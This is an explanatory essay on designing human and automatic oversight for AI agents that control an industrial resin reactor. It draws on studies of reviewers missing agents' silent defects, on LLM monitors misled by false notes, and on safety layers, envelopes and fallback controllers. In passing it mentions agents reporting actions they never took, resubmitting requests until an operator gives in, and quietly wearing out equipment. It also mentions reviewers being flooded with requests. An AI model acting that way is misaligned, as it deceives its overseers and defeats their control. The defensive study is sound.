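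The software was 99 per cent accurate in controlled tests but made mistakes in cafés. Near Seattle, it counted reflections in a steel fridge and recorded five cartons of oat milk as ten. Retraining it for seasonal cups and packaging could take up to six weeks, and the developers sometimes learned about new products only when the products reached the shelves. In Graham, Texas, a store manager lost her count halfway through because of poor Wi-Fi. Her managers had already ruled out counting by hand, so the store had no usable figure.

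The story from Texas is one manager's account, which The Next Web retells from another publication, and it does not show that Starbucks banned hand counts everywhere. Even a local ban removes the easiest way to discover that the software is wrong, because staff have no reason to count the milk cartons themselves if their store may use only the software's figure.

Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April 2026 that it was dropping the tool, and on 18 May it told staff to count by hand again. "When it fell short, we listened to feedback and changed course," a spokesperson said. The company had been less candid in February, when it answered reports of miscounts by saying the tool had improved product availability. NomadGo's chief executive blamed a change of leadership and strategy, and the executive who had praised the tool at its launch had resigned in September. So the errors may not have been the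 only reason for the decision, and Starbucks might have kept the tool longer if someone more powerful had defended it.

Other companies limit their agents before anything goes wrong. Some of the software companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed kept their more capable agents out of production. When Waymo's cars began to overwhelm its remote staff, the company suspended its taxi service within about an hour. These cases do not support the idea that over-trust is inevitable, but they also do not show how common restraint is. The Next Web suspects that plenty of companies quietly keep bad tools, and companies that do so rarely announce it.

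Much of the difference between these cases seems to come from who bears the losses when the system is wrong. When Starbucks miscounted its milk, it risked running out of something it wanted to sell. When Robodebt overestimated a debt, the government received money, and the Post Office likewise collected shortfalls that had never existed. Those losses fell on people outside the organisation, who struggled to make anyone listen. A chemical company is closer to Starbucks as long as its agent's mistakes only ruin batches, but closer to the Post Office if the agent saves money by slowly wearing out the equipment or by taking a small risk of a toxic leak. The wear may not show for years, and the neighbours would bear much of the harm from a leak.

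Starbucks could also go back easily because its staff still knew how to count by hand. It restored the old method within a day by sending a memo. A chemical plant that has lost its experienced operators cannot do the same, so a company that wants to be able to go back has to keep paying for skills it hardly ever uses.

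## What makes human oversight effective

A company that keeps its skilled operators still has to decide what they should oversee, and when. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on AI agents, criticises the common belief that putting a person in the loop is enough to achieve oversight. An agent can fail when it turns a goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. Developers therefore have to design ways for users to notice and correct these failures.

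### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The resin company could ask an operator to approve each setpoint change before the agent makes it. It could let the agent act alone while the operator watches the reactor and steps in when necessary. Or its engineers could set the agent's goals and limits in advance and review the results after each batch or each month.

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | When people find the problem |
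|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A single bad value, such as a setpoint of 94 °C | Harm from a series of changes that each look reasonable | Before the change |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A reactor that responds badly, whatever the reason | Harm that develops too fast to stop, or too slowly to see in one shift | Minutes after the change |
| Setting goals and reviewing results | A missing limit, worn equipment or a slow decline in quality | A runaway in progress | Before the agent starts, or days to months after the change |

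How well approval works depends on how much detail the operator sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. An operator may agree to "slow the feed for an hour" without seeing that the agent has entered 700 litres a minute instead of 70.

Monitoring works only if there is time to notice a problem, work out what to do and let the plant respond before harm occurs. If an operator checks the temperature trend every five minutes, needs three minutes to find the cause and waits two more for extra cooling to take effect, the whole process takes ten minutes in the worst case. The reactor with two competing agents reached its alarm after 11 minutes.

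Human reviewers can miss harm that builds up gradually. An AI agent might run a cooling pump slightly too fast in every batch to save a few minutes. Each change would look acceptable and every shift normal, but the pump would wear out in one year instead of five. Only someone who compared months of vibration readings would be likely to notice.

Companies can combine these forms, and software developers already do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers who use agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning the work with it. They then watched it in real time and reviewed the result.

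### Four conditions for the person who oversees

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose that on the hot July afternoon the agent asks an operator to approve a rise from 80 to 84 °C with the feed at 100 litres a minute.

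Causal power means the operator can change the outcome. A "reject" button gives the operator this power only if the agent then leaves the setpoint alone. If the agent goes ahead whenever nobody answers within a minute, or resubmits the request until somebody gives in, the operator has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The operator needs the temperature of the cooling water, the speed of the pumps and an estimate of the heat the reaction will produce at 84 °C. The agent's own summary is a poor source for this information, since agents sometimes report actions they haven't taken. The operator doesn't need perfect knowledge, and can see that the cooling jacket won't remove enough heat without knowing why the agent chose 84 °C.

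Self-control means the operator can choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention long enough to do so. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The reactor operator's mind may wander too.

An operator has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A bonus for finishing batches early works against this. Accountability can too, because an operator who must justify every rejection in a written report may find it easier to approve.

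On this account, the first three conditions also determine whether a person is morally responsible. To blame the operator for the lost batch, a company would have to show that the operator had a working veto, the cooling data and a reasonable chance of staying alert. If it can't, whoever arranged the job is responsible.

The conditions are a useful checklist, but they do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose, because overseeing a reactor requires more than overseeing a tool that sorts job applications. They derive the conditions by argument and do not test them on people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from research on job design. It suggests that satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, which would be a reason not to reduce the overseer's job to pressing "approve".

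### Forty-eight seconds

Even a well-informed and motivated operator has limited time. If the agent requests 600 approvals in an eight-hour shift, the operator has 48 seconds for each. If breaks, alarms and phone calls take three hours, that falls to 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is long enough to spot a setpoint of 94 °C but probably not to work out whether 84 °C is safe with today's feed and cooling water.

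Suppose a proper check takes four minutes, so the operator could do 120 in an uninterrupted shift. The company could ask the operator to glance at all 600 proposals, or it could select 120 for a proper check and let the agent carry out the rest. In this invented example, ten of the 600 proposals are wrong. A glance catches 20 per cent of the wrong proposals and a proper check catches 75 per cent.

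| What the operator does | Wrong proposals seen | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at all 600 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Checks the 120 that software ranks as riskiest | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Checks 120 chosen at random | 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Asking for fewer approvals halves the number of bad changes, but only if the software finds most of the bad proposals. The plant's safety then depends partly on how the software ranks proposals. The ranking should not depend on the agent's own confidence, because an agent that lacks a fact about the plant may be confident and wrong. A simple rule, such as selecting every change that raises the heat or reduces the cooling for approval, would be easier to test.

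*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that run commands on computers. It assumes that reviewers tire, and argues that asking them to approve too many actions can reduce overall safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

### What happens when people oversee agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well people oversee AI, mostly with agents that write software or use websites. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the program for each task, and the participant decided whether to hand it over. In a third of the tasks the program was correct, and in another third it visibly failed an automatic check. In the rest it passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as a billing program that ignored refunds instead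 of subtracting them. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they looked for problems beyond running the required check, but often what they did could not have revealed the defect. In 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant. Similarly, an operator who confirms that the reactor is at 80 °C and the valve is responding has learned nothing about whether the jacket can cope with 84 °C.

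Knowledge of the task seemed to matter more than practice with AI. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that people need to keep practising a job to supervise a machine that does it.

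Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, which is too few to measure how fast vigilance fades, though the result justifies further research. The overall success rate should not be applied to a plant, because success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task.

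Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites with four oversight strategies. The agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct a problematic action to the same extent once it was visible. It seems easier to prevent a bad action by discussing the plan than to catch it in progress. The resin company's operator might therefore do more good by telling the agent about the warm water at the start of the shift than by watching the screen all afternoon.

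Showing people more of what an agent does has had disappointing results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also says that visibility alone does not ensure oversight, and recommends giving people evidence of what happened, such as screenshots, after the agent has finished. In an industrial plant, that evidence would be an instrument reading instead of a message from the agent.

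The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people adjust their oversight to the risk, the complexity of the task and the time they have, and supervise the agent less as they grow more confident in it. This is sensible in principle, but operators may gain most of their confidence on ordinary days and then rely on it in unusual conditions such as a heatwave.

### Can a rule that requires oversight do harm?

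Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that a person keep discretion over the decision, and others require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

He first cites evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They follow an algorithm's wrong advice, and when they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has led to more detention. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations has not reliably helped, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

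Green then argues that ineffective oversight gives false reassurance. People object to an algorithm because it makes errors or ignores something important. The government answers that a person will have the final say, so the objection loses its force even though the algorithm hasn't improved. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the program. Green replies that a program can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

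Such rules also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system. The manager of the resin plant would be in a similar position after giving an operator 48 seconds per decision and then disciplining that operator for a bad one.

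Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. He does not want to let algorithms decide alone.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but don't think it justifies dismissing oversight. They cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and argue that nobody can judge whether oversight works before defining what would make it effective. Green agrees that better design might help and calls the size of the improvement an open question, so their reply does not refute him. But it suggests that his evidence applies to particular arrangements, many of which failed at least one of the four conditions.

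Much of that evidence also comes from decisions about people, where experts disagree about the right answer and an override can itself do serious harm. Physics determines whether a reactor can get rid of its heat, and an operator who refuses a hotter setpoint usually loses only some production. Green's point about false reassurance applies better to reactors. If a company would not trust its agent to run the reactor alone, its safety case depends on the operator, and it needs evidence about how often that operator catches a bad setpoint. Process safety already has a version of this rule in HSE's figure of one mishandled alarm in ten.

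### When a person should stay in the decision

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) ask when a person should be part of a decision at all. They use "the control problem" to mean people's tendency to become complacent, over-reliant or too timid when they supervise a reliable system. They argue that, except in special circumstances, organisations should not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task or at a distinct part of it. They consider it most promising to divide the work so that highly capable tools and people each do what they are best at.

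An agent that is only slightly better than the operators may be the most awkward case. It is right often enough to dull their attention and wrong often enough to need it. Whether an operator's approval then helps depends on what happens after a rejection. Let p again be the share of proposals that are wrong and d the share of those that the operator catches. Let r be the share of good proposals that the operator rejects by mistake, and q the chance that the operator's own replacement is wrong. Approval reduces the number of errors only if

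p·d·(1 − q) > (1 − p)·r·q

With p = 1 per cent, d = 30 per cent and q = 5 per cent, the two sides are equal when r is about 6 per cent. An operator who rejects a larger share of good proposals than that adds more errors than they remove.

If rejecting a proposal only keeps the reactor at a setpoint known to be safe, q is close to zero and the veto does little damage. This supports letting a person veto changes that add heat, but not every change, because an operator who rejects a cut in the feed while the cooling is failing leaves the reactor in danger.

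The requirement that a tool be significantly better than people is also hard to apply in a plant. An agent may be better on average but worse on the hottest days, which is why Zerilli and colleagues allow for comparing the parts of a task separately. A new agent has no record in the rare situations that matter most. A few hundred good batches can show that it saves energy, but not that it would handle a failing pump better than an experienced operator.

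### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify suitable oversight measures. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

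Sterz and colleagues quote Article 14(4) from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. It requires that the people in charge be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Under the same paragraph, people must be able to keep in mind that they may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the paragraph calls automation bias. The duty is to make this awareness possible, not to show that operators rely on the system to the right degree. Sterz and colleagues find the item out of place because automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that affect oversight, including exhaustion. Awareness alone is also a weak defence, since a warning had less effect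 than seeing a failure in Bahner and colleagues' life-support experiment.

Article 14's requirement to halt in a safe state is useful for a plant because a stop button that only switches off the agent leaves the feed running at the last setpoint, which may be the dangerous one. A safe halt for the resin reactor means closing the feed and keeping the cooling on. The article is weaker on information. Sterz and colleagues note that it requires people to understand the system's output but does not mention its input, so an operator might interpret a recommendation correctly without learning that it is based on a reading from a faulty thermometer.

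These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general. An agent that adjusts a reactor's setpoints but has no control over its safety trip might therefore fall outside Article 14, though a company may have good reasons to follow the article anyway.

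### Remedies with evidence behind them

Deciding before seeing the advice has some of the best experimental support. The operator first writes down the highest temperature that seems safe today, and only then sees that the agent proposes 84 °C. In experiments cited by Green and by Sterz and colleagues, this kind of exercise reduced over-reliance or improved joint decisions, though people were less willing to accept a system that required it. It takes too long to do 600 times a shift, and it may make people cling to their first opinion, as the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study tended to do. It is best kept for a few important decisions, such as approving the plan for a batch.

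Adding friction at irreversible steps is sensible, but the evidence for it is thinner. The agent can lower a setpoint and raise it again, but it cannot take a catalyst back out of the tank, so it should stop and wait for confirmation before adding one. The blogger Changkun summarises a study in which confirmation at such points cut the time to finish a task by about 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it to the alternatives. These figures measure speed and preference, not whether people caught more mistakes.

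Independent readings help when the operator knows which one to check. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites experiments in which explanations led people to accept both right and wrong answers, while a source they could check helped them tell the two apart. He proposes that an agent state, with every important decision, the condition under which it would have decided differently. The resin agent might write, "I chose 84 °C because the cooling water is at 15 °C; above 20 °C I would have stayed at 80." The operator can check that against the thermometer in a few seconds. Lumbroso illustrates the method with case studies of his own work but does not claim that they prove it. Putting a reading on the screen also doesn't guarantee that the operator will act on it, since the students Skitka and colleagues studied often followed the aid when their gauges contradicted it.

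Bahner and colleagues' training result supports the use of rehearsed failures, as does the programming study, less directly. Halfway through that study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the participants how their first three programs had performed. The participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, though practice with the tasks may explain part of the rise. If the effect of seeing a failure fades as quickly as the study suggests, a plant would need regular drills rather than a single training course.

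One way to run such drills is to mix false proposals into the operator's normal work, while software stops them from reaching the reactor. This would also measure the catch rate that a safety case needs. If the operator catches 35 of 50 false proposals, the estimated rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 83. The false proposals have to resemble the mistakes the company fears, because an operator who catches a proposal of 840 °C may still miss one of 84 °C.

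### Can another model do the checking?

A second AI model does not get tired and can read 600 proposals in a shift, but it may still defer to what it is told. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that inspect computer code for security flaws with the help of notes from an analysis program. They ran 16,572 inspections with eleven model configurations, using 916 pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing.

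False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never reduced accuracy significantly. The models tended to look for the check and find it when a note raised an alarm, but an assurance gave them little reason to look. In a reactor, false assurances are more dangerous than false alarms, because a supervising model that believes a false note saying "cooling is sufficient" can let the tank overheat, while a false alarm usually only wastes time.

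Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best wording improved results in one set of tests but not in another. Verifying each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points in a test on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

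The study covers isolated pieces of code and notes from an analysis program, not agents that supervise other agents in a plant. Its models could also see the code and check every claim against it. A supervising model can check the resin agent's claims only if it receives the temperatures, flows and command log directly from the plant, because otherwise it has only the agent's own account of what it did.

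Earlier experiments had mixed results. In Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone plant, using a language model as judge made the smallest agent perform worse, whereas Shin's second model, which checked only for critical omissions, worked well. Giving a model a narrow question with its own data therefore seems more promising than asking it for a general verdict on another model's plan. The company could use fixed rules to block forbidden values, have a model compare each of the agent's claims with the instrument readings, and send the operator only the disagreements. But if both models come from the same developer or were trained on much the same text, they may both wrongly treat 84 °C as safe, and the operator will see no disagreement.

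## Limits that hold when the agent and its overseer are both wrong

The resin company therefore needs protections that work even when the agent, the model that checks it and the operator are all wrong. It already has one, the trip that ended the July batch.

### Layers of protection

Process engineers arrange such protections in layers. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industry, shows them as rings around the process (IEC, 2003). The innermost ring is the control system and the operators who supervise it. The next layers, such as automatic trips and mechanical protection, prevent an accident. The layers outside those limit the damage, and the outermost are the emergency plans of the plant and the community.

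The standard grades automatic safety functions by how much they reduce risk. A function at safety integrity level 1 reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level, up to level 4, multiplies that range by ten. The resin reactor's trip fails once in a hundred demands, so it reduces risk by a factor of 100, the top of level 1.

An ordinary control system can count as a layer of protection, but IEC credits it with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10 unless its makers build it to the safety standard. An industrial agent that writes setpoints acts as part of the control system. The company should therefore claim very little risk reduction for any check that runs inside the agent's own software, however sophisticated.

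### What independence is worth

Suppose the agent issues one command a year that would wreck the reactor if nothing stopped it. A human check misses it one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the expected number of accidents is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. The expected number is much higher if both safeguards rely on the same false reading.

| What the layers share | Human check fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
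|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | 0.001 |
| The human sees only the agent's false reading | Always | 1 time in 100 | 0.01 |
| The human and the trip both depend on the false reading | Always | Always | 1 |

The company has the same two protections in every row. In the last row, neither gives any protection, because the agent, the operator and the trip all rely on the same faulty thermometer.

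Real plants usually fall somewhere between the first row and the last. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) points out that treating partly dependent layers as independent may be too optimistic, while giving them no credit at all is pessimistic. Let s be the share of harmful commands that come from a false reading common to all the layers. The expected number of accidents a year is then

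(1 − s) × 0.001 + s × 1

If s is only 1 per cent, the result is about 0.011, eleven times the figure for independent layers. Replacing the trip with one ten times as reliable would lower this only to about 0.010, because the new trip would rely on the same thermometer. Giving the trip a separate thermometer would lower it far more.

A safeguard must be independent at every step, from detecting a danger to stopping it. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes a complete layer as one that can "detect – think – do". The trip therefore needs its own thermometer, logic and feed-line valve.

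Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, applies the same rule to people. HSE gives a company no credit for operators as an independent layer if they rely on the control system's own sensor, act through equipment that belongs to another layer or have other demands on their time. By that standard, an operator who approves setpoints from the agent's screen while answering the telephone would not count in the calculation, though they may still catch some mistakes.

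A second thermometer may not be independent either, because resin could coat two identical probes in the same part of the tank and make both read too low. IEC asks designers to consider such common causes, and gives the example of material that plugs both a relief valve and a sensor. It also discourages using the same sensor or valve for control and protection if its failure would create the danger that the protection must stop. Companies may share one only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Operators also normally need a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the computer that runs the trip.

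The two systems are less separate than they used to be. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes designs that range from complete separation, often with equipment from different suppliers, to control and safety programs that run in the same controller. Designs between these extremes share a network, and sometimes the workstation engineers use to program both systems. Suppliers of integrated systems can compensate with different hardware, separate processors and access controls, and outside bodies certify the designs. But if an agent can use a shared workstation, a single access control failure could let it change the trip.

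Adding an agent can also make a trip inadequate without changing it. IEC requires designers to write down what they expect to trigger a safety function, and how often. If the agent runs the reactor closer to its limits, so that the trip is needed ten times a year instead of once, the expected number of accidents rises tenfold, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

### Envelopes, rates and totals

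The trip acts only after something has gone badly wrong. An operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the company allows the reactor to run, can block many bad commands earlier. The resin agent's separate limits on temperature and feed did not catch the dangerous combination in July.

A better envelope limits temperature and feed rate in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reaction makes 10 × F × 1.05^(T − 80) kW of heat at temperature T and feed rate F. The jacket removes 20 × (T − W) kW when the cooling water is at W degrees. The company could refuse any command that would leave less than 100 kW of spare cooling.

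| Water | Setpoint and feed | Heat made | Heat removed | Spare cooling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 84 °C, 100 l/min | 1,216 kW | 1,440 kW | 224 kW | Allow |
| 25 °C | 80 °C, 100 l/min | 1,000 kW | 1,100 kW | 100 kW | Allow |
| 25 °C | 84 °C, 70 l/min | 851 kW | 1,180 kW | 329 kW | Allow |
| 25 °C | 84 °C, 100 l/min | 1,216 kW | 1,180 kW | −36 kW | Refuse |

The last row is the July batch. The rule blocks it without knowing why the agent wanted to hurry.

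A rate limit restricts how fast the agent can move within the envelope. At 0.5 °C a minute, going from 80 to 84 °C takes eight minutes, which gives an operator some chance to notice. But small steps can still add up. An agent that raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C every hour moves it 4 °C over an eight-hour shift, and no single step looks alarming. A cumulative limit of 2 °C a shift would stop it after four steps.

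Engineers have to decide what a cumulative limit should count. Ten steps up and ten steps down leave the setpoint where it started, but they wear out the valve. For a cooling pump that runs slightly too fast in every batch, the useful limit is on hours per month above normal speed, because those hours shorten the pump's life.

All these limits belong in software that the agent cannot change, like the program that refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands in the Korean plant. Even then, the envelope does not replace the trip, because the envelope relies on a measurement of the water temperature. Unless its makers build it to the safety standard, it should get no more credit than any other part of the control system.

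### A simple controller in reserve

After an envelope blocks a command, someone or something still has to run the reactor. The Simplex design provides for this. As Misra and colleagues summarise it, an advanced controller that engineers cannot easily verify may run the system only while a trusted decision module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, does the same for controllers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, which include language-model agents. It checks these controllers while they run.

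In the resin plant, the agent would be the advanced controller. The fallback could be the existing PID controllers with a fixed recipe of 80 °C and 70 litres a minute, which leaves 400 kW of spare cooling even with water at 25 °C. A short program would select which of the two runs the plant.

The difficult part is the timing, because the program has to switch while the fallback can still recover. If the temperature can rise by r degrees a minute and the fallback needs d minutes to stop the rise, the reactor stays below a maximum temperature only if the switch happens at or before

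T(switch) = T(max) − r × d

If the maximum is 90 °C, the temperature rises 1 °C a minute and the fallback takes four minutes to work, the program must switch to it at 86 °C. If the program waits until 89 °C, the mixture reaches 93 °C. If the fallback takes eight minutes, the program must switch at 82 °C, which is within the agent's normal range.

The guarantee depends on accurate values of r and d. A runaway reaction speeds up as it heats, so engineers have to use the fastest temperature rise that could occur, which they may underestimate. The decision program also needs its own thermometer. Still, engineers have a much better chance of verifying a short program and a fixed recipe than an agent that writes its own plans.

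### Testing a command on a simulated plant

Another approach is to try each proposed command on a digital twin first. *From Detection to Action* describes such a system for handling plant faults. A conventional program detects the fault, then one language-model agent chooses a path to recovery and another proposes commands. A simulator runs the commands on the twin, and fixed rules check the result against interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and permitted valve speeds. If the proposal fails, the software sends back the reason and the agents try again. If they run out of attempts, the safety system takes over.

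The June 2026 experiments were all simulated. One modeled a stirred tank with a cooling jacket, much like the resin reactor, and tested three kinds of fault. Agents using GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in 28 of 30 runs, and those using the older GPT-4o-mini did so in 23 of 30. When the cooling valve was stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in four of ten. A run took less than a minute on average, which is fast enough for a reactor that overheats in 11 minutes but much too slow for a power grid.

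The paper counts a run as a failure if the agents used up their attempts and the fallback had to act, even if the plant kept running. Those failures are fairly encouraging for anyone designing limits, because the checks kept inadequate proposals from reaching the plant. In one successful run, deposits had reduced the cooling, and the temperature kept rising with the cooling valve almost fully open. The agents did what somebody should have done in July and cut the feed.

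But a twin can test a command only against faults that someone has modelled. In the experiments, the agents were also told which fault had occurred, and the twin was assumed to represent the plant well. Suppose scale builds up in the resin reactor's jacket, so that the jacket removes 17 kW instead of 20 for each degree of temperature difference, and nobody updates the twin. With water at 25 °C, the twin predicts 100 kW of spare cooling at 80 °C and 100 litres a minute. In the real reactor, heat exceeds cooling by 65 kW. The twin would approve a command that overheats the reactor, and it would do the same if it started from a false temperature reading. A twin catches many bad commands, but it isn't an independent safety layer if it shares its data or assumptions with the agent.

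### Judging the action apart from the diagnosis

An agent may correctly report that the cooling is failing and still propose a change that breaks a procedure or comes too late. ADMITBench, a draft white paper published by Misra and colleagues in August 2026, therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

Each proposal has to pass five gates in turn. The first checks that the record is complete and valid, and the second checks that the evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant. The third checks whether the proposal addresses the hazard that matters. The fourth checks authority and procedure, and the fifth predicts the physical consequences over a period that the agent cannot shorten. The gates use fixed rules and plant models rather than another language model.

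ADMITBench gives no overall score to a proposal that fails any gate. When it ranks acceptable proposals, it gives physical consequences a weight of 30 per cent. If it used only the weighted average, a plan that bursts the tank could score zero for physical consequences and still get 70 per cent with perfect marks elsewhere. The framework also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper answers, so an agent that does not know the cause of a fault can still pass by asking for help.

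ADMITBench tests advice, and its publication is not evidence that any agent is safe. Two of its four authors work for the company Refiant and two at Imperial College London. The first release covers one reactor and one distillation column, both written within the same project, and the white paper does not compare models. Misra and colleagues state that passing the tests neither certifies a system nor permits its use in a plant. A gate also cannot catch a hazard that the plant's rules leave out.

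### The joint guidance of December 2025

Government agencies have recommended several of these protections. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, with the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed first, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises owners of critical infrastructure and imposes no legal duties.

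It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It says they are typically used in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and that most AI used closer to the equipment is likely to be predictive machine learning.

The agencies want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output by other means, including their own senses, and to keep the skills needed to run equipment without it. They say companies should log the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

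Under the guidance, companies should have a failsafe that can return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They should set performance and safety thresholds below which this happens. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, because adding it to a plant creates new ways for the whole system to fail.

These are sensible requests, but CISA and its partners leave owners to decide how reliable a human in the loop has to be and how quickly the fallback must act. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network and give the AI no lasting access back in, which suits an AI that advises better than one that acts. An agent that writes setpoints needs some path into the plant, so its owner has to guard that path closely.

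### Safety standards and machinery law

Binding rules for AI are at an earlier stage. IEC 61511 still has no edition written with language-model agents in mind, since the collection IEC (2026) published in February contains the 2016 version of the standard's main part with a 2017 amendment. The standard's general rules on separation still apply to an agent.

The broader standard behind it, IEC 61508, is being revised. The second edition dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists the third as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC, the new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, and its second part adds requirements on common-cause failures.

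BSI's draft *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* sorts AI software into classes. Roughly, existing safety methods are enough to develop and review class I software, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods. The draft covers class I, and class II if developers also follow a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but it makes no such provision for class III. A large language model probably belongs in class III today, because nobody can review billions of trained numbers the way an engineer reviews the logic of a safety trip. The final text may differ from the draft.

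The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, deals with AI more directly. As adopted, it requires that a control system with "self-evolving" behaviour never make a machine act beyond its defined task and space of movement, so it legally requires an envelope. An outside body must assess any machine learning with such behaviour that performs a safety function. It is debatable whether a model that stops learning after training counts as self-evolving. An agent that only chooses setpoints performs no safety function, so the resin company's simplest option is to keep the agent separate from the trip.

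### An envelope can have gaps too

One objection is that an envelope is itself a specification. The engineers who forgot about warm water when they set the agent's limits could forget it again when they write the envelope, and the envelope would then fail at the same time as the agent.

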